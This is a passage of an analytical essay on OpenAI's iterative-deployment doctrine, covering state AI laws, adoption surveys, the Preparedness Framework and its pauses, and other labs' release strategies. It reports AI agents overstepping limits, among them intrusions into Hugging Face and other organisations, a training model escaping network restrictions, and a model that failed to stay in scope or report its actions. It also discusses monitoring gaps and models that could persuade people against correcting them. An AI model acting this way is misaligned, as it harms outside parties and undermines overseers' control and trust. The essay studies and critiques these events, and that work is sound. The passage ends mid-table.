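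The three state laws in the table address them mainly by making developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that Illinois adds independent audits. New York's law also addresses the lack of outside scrutiny of models before release, which the Hugging Face case exposed. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers will have to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the stricter duties, since those apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

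The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to report incidents still makes sense when the next model arrives, whereas a list of forbidden capabilities might not. However, disclosure helps only if someone reads the reports and can act on them.

Adaptation can also go backwards. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

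At the federal level, six companies including OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. On 3 December the signatories set deadlines of the end of 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the promises checkable, but a company that misses one will break no law.

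Binding federal rules became somewhat more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting the bill to preserve stronger state laws and require developers to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The president could still veto it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to the proposal's three-year override of state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

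### Firms that use AI without changing much

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. The share answering yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, though adoption of a new technology often speeds up after a slow start.

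Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the Bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted both series with a gap between them. Among firms with at least 250 employees, reported use was about 13% in September 2025 under the old question and 40.7% in October 2026 under the new one. Much of this threefold rise may have come from the new wording.

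Other surveys give still higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, a period that covers most of the time since ChatGPT came out.

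Small businesses show a similar pattern. In a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended its training programme for owners, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. About 74% of the users had no formal policy on how their staff could use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for such training are probably keener on new tools than most. Since most of those using AI still have no formal policy for their staff, firms in general have probably got further with using AI than with managing it.

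A supporter of the doctrine can read these results as good news, because the economy has had four years of AI with little disruption, as one would expect while the stakes are low. A sceptic can reply that firms have hardly begun to adapt and will have to do so when much more capable systems arrive. Executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. At least one group is wrong, and if it is the employees, few of them will be preparing for job losses.

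### Workers aged 22 to 25

The most discussed sign of disruption is in young people's employment. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

AI is a plausible cause of the drop in junior hiring, because it does many of the routine tasks that firms give to beginners. Another possible cause is that technology companies hired too many junior staff during the pandemic and stopped when interest rates rose. Rates climbed steeply in 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release, so timing alone cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing jobs within the same company would help, since higher rates affect the whole company, but a company might still cut junior programmers first for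 reasons unrelated to AI. Looking at AI-exposed jobs outside the technology industry, such as customer service, would be more useful because those jobs had a smaller hiring boom to reverse.

If AI is the cause, the gap partly supports the doctrine's prediction that weaker systems will reveal a problem while it is still limited to some workers. But society will have adapted only if the gap closes because firms find new work for beginners or governments help them train for other jobs. If the gap persists while models improve, early release will have shown people the problem without giving them enough time to deal with it.

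### What voters know and want

The American public is paying attention to AI. In one exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). At least one newly elected member had called for a pause in AI development.

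However, the poll combined two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills or a nearby building site would have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI. Paying attention to AI is also different from understanding it. People can distrust a technology without knowing what it can do, or trust it because they last tried it two years ago. To measure understanding, a survey would have to ask people what current models can do, compare their answers with test results, and repeat this as the models change.

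The ballot measures are better evidence that people are starting to "figure out what they want", since they are decisions with legal effect. But they concern where companies may put buildings, and voters have had far fewer chances to decide what AI systems should be allowed to do or how fast developers should build them.

### Compared with a later release

None of these dates shows by itself whether iterative deployment helped. Forty-four months may be slow, but if OpenAI had kept its chatbots private, the laws might have taken longer or never come. On the other hand, the releases helped create the rush that society now has to adapt to.

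Both effects matter for the time available:

time to adapt = date of dangerous capability − date when public experience begins

Suppose an early release gives the public experience with AI *d* years sooner, but also brings dangerous capabilities *s* years sooner by attracting investment and rivals. Society then gains *d* − *s* years to adapt. If people met chatbots two years earlier than they otherwise would have, and dangerous systems arrive one year earlier, society gains a year. If the dangerous systems arrive three years earlier, it loses a year.

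Nobody has measured either number. Alexander observed that rivals had comparable language models within months, so another company would probably have released a chatbot soon, which suggests that *d* was small for OpenAI alone. Having rivals so close behind would make *s* smaller too, unless they were holding back until ChatGPT's success changed their minds. Experience with AI may also shorten the time society needs, an effect the formula leaves out. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that first-hand use had let people join the debate about AI more effectively than they could have without it.

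The history of the EU's AI Act gives some support to that claim. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and the proposal already included rules for high-risk uses. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models later and did most of the work on it after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Yet that chapter already applies, while the high-risk rules will not start until December 2027, as one would expect if public experience speeds up lawmaking. The comparison is imperfect, because a single office can supervise a few large developers more easily than 27 countries can supervise every employer that uses hiring software.

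The best argument that the doctrine helps society adapt is how much changed after ChatGPT came out. At the time, no comprehensive AI law was in force in the EU or the United States, and AI was not a major issue in elections. Four years later, the EU can fine developers, three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models, and AI has influenced a national election. A few published papers about a private system would probably not have produced as much. If OpenAI had released its models late, the strongest ones would have reached a society with fewer AI laws and less practice in dealing with AI, unless governments had known about the private work and prepared for it.

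### Developers who ask for more time

The best evidence on the other side comes from the developers. In April 2026 Altman expected periods in which OpenAI and others would have to solve serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". In June Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation able to slow development when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". By September Pachocki was urging companies to slow down voluntarily. The same month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

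These calls are consistent with OpenAI's 2023 statement that slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt", even if the technical problems of alignment did not require it. But they count against the idea that releasing models one after another provides enough time by itself, because the people best placed to know what is coming were asking for more. Alexander had said in 2023 that OpenAI's own reasons required something similar.

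Their statements are weaker evidence than they appear. A leading company benefits if its rivals slow down too, and a company that calls for everyone to act together gives up little until the others agree. Much of the concern in September was also about whether developers' safeguards could keep up, which is a different problem from whether schools, courts and employers can. The June statement is more relevant because it explicitly mentions society's resilience.

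In that statement, Altman and Pachocki also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and said AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The last of the EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI will take effect five months later.

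## When OpenAI says it would stop deploying

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployments" could at some point shift, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment", meaning its policy of releasing one model after another. Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race.

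Soares read the sentence in Altman's draft, told him it was too vague to understand, and asked him to spell it out. The draft had promised only to change "our plans", and the published version added "around continuous deployment". The addition clarified which plans would change, but not what would count as a shift, who would decide that it had happened, or what OpenAI would do next. It also narrowed the promise, because "our plans" could have covered training models as well as releasing them, and much of what OpenAI stopped in 2026 was training.

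In its 2025 text, OpenAI went further in describing what it might do if an ordinary release became too risky. It could confine a model to constrained settings, offer it only to trusted users, or withhold the model and release only the tools and technologies it had produced. All three options would let OpenAI continue with less exposure. OpenAI still did not explain how outsiders could tell when an ordinary release had become too risky.

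### The Preparedness Framework as a stopping rule

A month later OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which is much closer to a testable rule. The policy deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers three kinds of capability, each with two levels: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

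| Level | Meaning | Example in cybersecurity | What OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls during development, and sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | The model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Sufficient safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified them, "halt further development" |

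An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough. It advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The executives responsible for OpenAI's revenue therefore also decide whether to stop deploying, overseen by a board committee.

OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or have no feasible way to undo it. Trial and error works only when there is time to notice an error and a way to repair it. The framework therefore covers the dangers that iterative deployment cannot handle, including problems that allow only one attempt. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that, although past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, new risks may call for safeguards against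 "harms that have never been realized".

The same criterion leaves much of the 2023 clause without a threshold at which OpenAI would stop deploying. Job losses spread over years are neither instantaneous nor clearly beyond remedy. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Critics objected that a sufficiently persuasive model might talk people out of correcting it, which would make the harm hard to remedy. The harm to ChatGPT users in distress is far less severe than the framework's threshold requires.

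The framework's treatment of competition seems to conflict with the 2023 clause, which made an unsafe race a reason to change course on deployment. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the provision fairly easy to check. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September posts about GPT-6 Astra.

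### An update that came too late

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The company's policy texts rarely include forecasts with deadlines, and this one seems to have been wrong.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework because it needed to go beyond its current approach. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical, using the 2025 definition almost word for word. On 28 September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind it had paused in August. It was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. In November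 OpenAI released a specialised hacking model and again used the label "Critical" under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The old levels therefore appear to have stayed in use until at least early November, while OpenAI added new practices around them. The delay mattered because the 2025 rule for Critical models was a placeholder. It required OpenAI to halt until it had worked out what safeguards such a model would need, which it had to do with the model already in development.

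### August: a partial halt

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls; the rest continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

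Pausing some of the work does not look like a halt to further development. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and that the halt applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, which it was then doing. The second answer shows a weakness in the rule, which is that OpenAI can end or avoid a halt by finishing a document that specifies safeguards and judging them sufficient itself.

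The post of 18 August announced a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and the early evidence about Astra. Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise to intervene when capabilities outran safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

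### Astra and the meaning of "Critical"

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. In the same post it said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Part of its evidence came from tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what score would block the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was close.

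The rollout began two days later, but OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which is the "trusted users" option from its 2025 text. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to proceed this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model released in November, also went to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

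So far, a "Critical" designation has led to a few weeks of restricted development followed by a restricted sale. The framework allows the release of a Critical model once the safeguards are sufficient, but many readers would expect more from the words "halt further development". Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, reached its first customers 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap was three weeks shorter than the median between OpenAI's recent major models, and it might have been even shorter without the August slowdown.

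### September: a second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's post of 18 November, so training must have resumed around the start of October. Since the condition was OpenAI's own confidence, nobody outside the company could check whether it had been met.

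During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up than earlier models.

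This is the clearest case of OpenAI stopping before release. The company found the fault in its own tests, and the fault had not harmed any customers. But Jain's "bar" was not one of the framework's capability levels, and OpenAI had not published it in a form that others could apply. A slightly different judgement about the trade-off could have led to a release, and outsiders would not have known that the bar had changed.

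In its 18 November post on managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI accepted that demanding more evidence of aligned behaviour during training would slow its releases but give it more confidence in their safety, according to IT之家's summary. On the same day, Altman defended iterative deployment at the DealBook summit in New York. IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展* reports his view that developers cannot understand AI's risks by working entirely in private and have to test the technology in the real world. He also admitted that safety, alignment and monitoring were becoming much harder as models improved. Slowing releases to gather more evidence is compatible with learning from deployment, and OpenAI's 2023 statement also held both positions.

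### Did the rule work, or did the scandal?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI said it would slow down when its models became too dangerous, and then did so even though this put it at some disadvantage. On a sceptical reading, it slowed down because its agents had broken into another company and politicians, regulators and the press were watching.

| Decision | Trigger | Harm to outsiders beforehand | Trigger published in advance? |
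|---|---|---|---|
| August training pause | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Yes, at Hugging Face | Only the Critical level |
| Limits on Astra | Critical rating in cybersecurity | None reported from Astra | Yes |
| September training pause | A model in training reached the internet | Agents had used government websites without authorisation | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Internal tests of staying within scope | None reported from this model | No |

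The announcement of 7 August is good evidence for the favourable reading. OpenAI acted on a danger it had defined more than a year earlier, before it was sure that Astra had crossed the line and before any outsider could have known about it. A company that responds only to scandals would have had little reason to volunteer the information. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI also said that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

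The timing fits the sceptical reading better. By 7 August OpenAI had known for more than two weeks that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and published its statement on pacing two days after California sued it. Only some of the political pressure favoured caution, though. CBS News noted in September that Trump had called worries about AI endangering humanity a "hoax", while figures in both parties wanted limits.

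OpenAI's actions before the scandal are more informative than the timing of its later announcements. After the alert of 27 June about agents going online, staff let the evaluation continue. Twelve days later, the company released GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in. Neither decision broke the framework's rule on halting development, which did not apply to Sol because it was rated High. Astra, the first model the rule did apply to, played no part in the break-in.

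OpenAI had therefore set its threshold for halting above the level at which its agents first caused trouble outside the company. It can fairly reply that the framework is meant to prevent thousands of deaths, which is a very different kind of harm from the loss of a few private code repositories. But a company that waits for the most dangerous capabilities before halting will learn about milder misbehaviour from the people who were harmed by it.

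The record suggests that the framework ensured OpenAI would treat Astra differently from earlier models, and that the break-in determined how much further the company went. The August measures covered training and testing that the framework had not singled out. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had previously missed some training runs in which models used tools.

### Wording that would have settled it

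Suppose OpenAI had published this rule in May 2026:

*If a model in training or testing reaches an outside system without permission, we will stop all tool-using runs of equally or more capable models within one hour. We will announce the stop within three days, and restart only when an outside assessor confirms that we have closed the route the model used.*

The details are illustrative, but the rule has a trigger that others can recognise, a deadline, and a condition for restarting that doesn't depend on the company's confidence. If agents had reached outside systems in the incidents behind the June alert, the rule would have required OpenAI to stop two weeks before the break-in. Stopping then, before there was a victim or any press coverage, would have been strong evidence for the favourable reading, while continuing would have clearly broken the rule. OpenAI had published no such rule,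 so its decision to continue was a mistake in hindsight but didn't break a promise of this kind.

The rule would also need a complete log of warnings, including those after which OpenAI kept deploying. If the public hears only about the times OpenAI stopped, it cannot tell how often the company saw a similar warning and continued.

OpenAI has since written one rule of roughly this kind. Under its August procedures, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert if the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is the most precise stopping rule the company has published, and its time limit lets outsiders judge whether it was followed. The rule may have failed within weeks. California alleges that the training run behind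 the September incident continued for two hours before people intervened. If that is true, and if the alert was of the most urgent kind, the delay was four times the limit.

OpenAI's leaders have begun to ask for capability limits set in advance. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. He gave neither the first limit nor a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed checking at the first threshold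 whether people can still monitor the models.

This is a better design than the 2023 clause, because everyone would know the trigger before a model reached it. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, because it barely reflected the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI says it would use other evaluations as well. It also wants the limits to apply across the industry, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. That is reasonable, but it gives each company a reason to wait for the others. In a September policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop", but it could have published a number for itself without anyone's agreement.

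### Models that do AI research

Learning from failures in use helps least when a model is close to automating AI research. The framework sets the Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a speed-up in OpenAI's progress that lasts several months. The speed-up must be large enough for OpenAI to gain a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks).

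The second test comes very late. If "several months" means three, then at four weeks per generation OpenAI would have built about three new generations by the time it knew it had crossed the threshold. In 2025, the company took six to seven months to produce its main fix for ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. At the same four-week pace, a fix that took as long would arrive six or seven generations after the model that needed it.

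Critics of the doctrine add that failures may become harder to see at the same time. If developers train away only the misbehaviour they observe, observed failures could fall towards zero while the underlying problem remains, which would look like progress. Developers may also tolerate more misbehaviour from a model that does more valuable work. Jain's trade-off between persistence and staying within scope is a mild example, though OpenAI chose caution in that case.

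OpenAI's answer in the framework is to halt at the Critical level, but the objection applies equally to a model slightly below it. Just below Critical, the only specific safeguards the framework lists for self-improvement are security controls, whereas for High cybersecurity it also lists safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use. OpenAI could still learn from weaker research agents, whose mistakes are easier to catch, and slow down well before the threshold. Slowing down in time would require forecasting when a model will reach the threshold, and iterative deployment was supposed to reduce the need for such forecasts.

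OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". But OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher, and Pachocki warned in November that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. OpenAI first released Astra 27 days after saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. At the pace in the framework's example, a self-improving AI system would advance almost a full generation in that time.

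## Comparing developers with different release strategies

Other developers have made different release choices with similar technology. Comparing their records with OpenAI's might give some idea of what would have happened if OpenAI had released its models later or kept them private, which OpenAI's record alone cannot show.

A comparison like this is a *natural experiment*, in which cases receive different treatments that no researcher assigned. One example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets south of the Thames, but only one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by that company and 315 per 10,000 supplied by the other. The customers were often neighbours and otherwise much alike, so little except the water could explain the gap.

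A natural experiment on iterative deployment needs developers that differ in release strategy, an outcome that observers can measure the same way for all of them (such as detection or correction time), and no other difference between the developers that could explain the result. AI companies meet the first requirement fairly well and the other two badly.

### A scale for release strategies

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, proposed a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. It has six levels:

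1. *Fully closed.* Nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher was an example.
2. *Gradual or staged.* The developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
3. *Hosted.* People use the system through the developer's own website or app, as with ChatGPT.
4. *API.* Programmers connect their own software to a system on the developer's servers, and the developer can track what they do.
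5. *Downloadable.* People can get the weights, but perhaps not the training data.
6. *Fully open.* The developer publishes everything, including the data. More than 1,000 researchers built the language model BLOOM this way.

A developer can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people. Solaiman's main point about the scale is that outsiders can study and audit a more open system more easily, but the developer has less control over how people use it.

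The scale is an incomplete measure of treatment because it describes how people get access to one system, while the doctrine is about a series of systems. Two developers might both sell access through an API, one releasing a slightly stronger model every two months and the other a far stronger one every three years. The scale would put them at the same level, although only the first is practising what OpenAI recommends. A better measure would add how long staff used a model before outsiders could, and how much stronger it was than the developer's previous release.

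### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and kept it for safety research. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic did not want its own safety research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It agreed with OpenAI that safety methods need repeated trial and correction, but it got its evidence mostly from training and evaluating models, whereas OpenAI stressed the limits of what it could learn in a lab.

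One result from that year counts against OpenAI's view. Anthropic was still withholding Claude from release when it developed the kind of sycophancy test that OpenAI later failed to run on GPT-4o. Private research had identified the problem more than two years before a wide release made it notorious. This is a single case, though, and the test could not have shown how much sycophancy would harm people in distress.

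Anthropic's second delay, unlike the first, was largely due to the model's hacking skills. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, the company said it would not make the model generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for cyber defence. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) described the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare.

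Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a check it had never done before. It planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview in releasing later models. The software vendor WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying that its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale.

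The Mythos restriction is quite close to OpenAI's doctrine, because Anthropic planned to learn from the delay and gave the model first to the people who most needed to adapt. But the general public got no experience with the model.

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

Safe Superintelligence differs most from OpenAI in its release strategy. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it as a "straight-shot" lab whose only product would be a safe superintelligence. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without the pressure of selling products along the way.

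In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether this was still the plan, and he replied "Maybe." Sutskever said the plan would avoid the "rat race" that companies in the market have to join, which forces difficult trade-offs. But he also saw value in letting the world see powerful AI, because reading an essay about such a system is nothing like watching one work. He now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and thought this might change his company's plans.

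Patel's second argument for gradual release was that he could not think of any other engineering discipline that had made its products safer mainly by thinking about safety. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them.

Both examples support the idea that use reveals failures, but aviation and Linux also relied on outside scrutiny. Independent investigators examine air crashes and publish the causes, and anyone can read Linux's source code. Users of an AI model usually have neither advantage. Harm from a chatbot can also be harder to notice than an air crash, since many of the people ChatGPT harmed in 2025 were alone with it.

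Sutskever answered that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, and that what mattered was what a company released first. He imagined a superintelligence that starts out like a very bright 15-year-old and learns each job by doing it, with some trial and error. This plan would move the trial and error to a stage when OpenAI expects mistakes to be much more serious.

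He also predicted that, as AI became visibly more powerful, rival companies would collaborate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and developers would become "much more paranoid". Much of this happened in 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for the industry to pace itself. But OpenAI became alarmed largely because of internal tests and its agents' break-ins, so developers did not need a public release to become worried.

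Safe Superintelligence is so far of little use as an untreated group for a natural experiment. It has no product, so it would have no failures in public use whether its methods were good or bad.

### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta began at the open end of the scale, releasing its Llama 2 model for download in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported Meta's argument that opening such tools to the public would make them safer because many developers would be tinkering with them. Sutskever, then at OpenAI, had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Meta's argument relies on OpenAI's premise that use reveals failures, but a developer that releases a model for download can't correct those failures for everyone.

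In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access would start with a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence. Google vetted these organisations and admitted only approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, told CNBC that starting this way gave Google "more confidence" and gave defenders early access to the model (reported in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*).

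The restricted stage lasted 13 days. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though Digital Trends reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* that people on Google's free plan still had to wait. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Thirteen days might be enough for defenders to fix some urgent flaws, but it is too short to learn much about slow harms. Use by a group of security specialists would also not show how the model treats more vulnerable users, such as lonely teenagers.

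xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has mostly released new models quickly and widely. Its chatbot, Grok, also answers people in public on the social network X, where Grok's mistakes are visible to everyone. Two of them are useful for comparing correction times.

### How quickly xAI corrected Grok

In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok raise a racial conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations, xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler. xAI disabled Grok's public replies on 8 July and launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed a change to the code that gave Grok its instructions, and said the change had been active for 16 hours. xAI corrected the July failure quickly, but had not prevented a failure similar to the one in May.

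From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images without their consent. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, who could still make these images. On 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still sometimes produced such images.

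| Failure | Approximate time to the main fix |
|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | 5 days |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, 2025 | 6 to 7 months |

Of the two quicker fixes, xAI's was seven times as fast as OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that xAI generally corrects failures faster. xAI could switch off public replies and undo a change to Grok's instructions, while OpenAI had to restore a whole model for 500 million people. Grok's posts were also public, so anyone could report them.

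The time taken to address a failure varied more within each company than between the two. xAI took at least twenty times as long to address the images as the antisemitic posts, and OpenAI took about forty times as long to address distress as sycophancy. The kind of failure seems to matter much more than the company.

The image case also shows that correction time depends partly on how willing a company is to act. Retraining a model to respond well to suicidal users takes months, but a company can turn off an image editor in an afternoon. xAI took two or three weeks because it chose to keep the feature running while it looked for narrower limits.

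### Similar accidents in testing

The closest comparison is between accidents in 2026, when several developers' agents got into outside computers during tests. These accidents are more alike than the Grok and ChatGPT failures because they involved similar models doing similar work. No customers were involved, so differences in the number of users matter less.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu news agency. The table lists these breaches alongside OpenAI's two intrusions.

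| Developer | Incident | Time from the start until the public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, July | 10 days |
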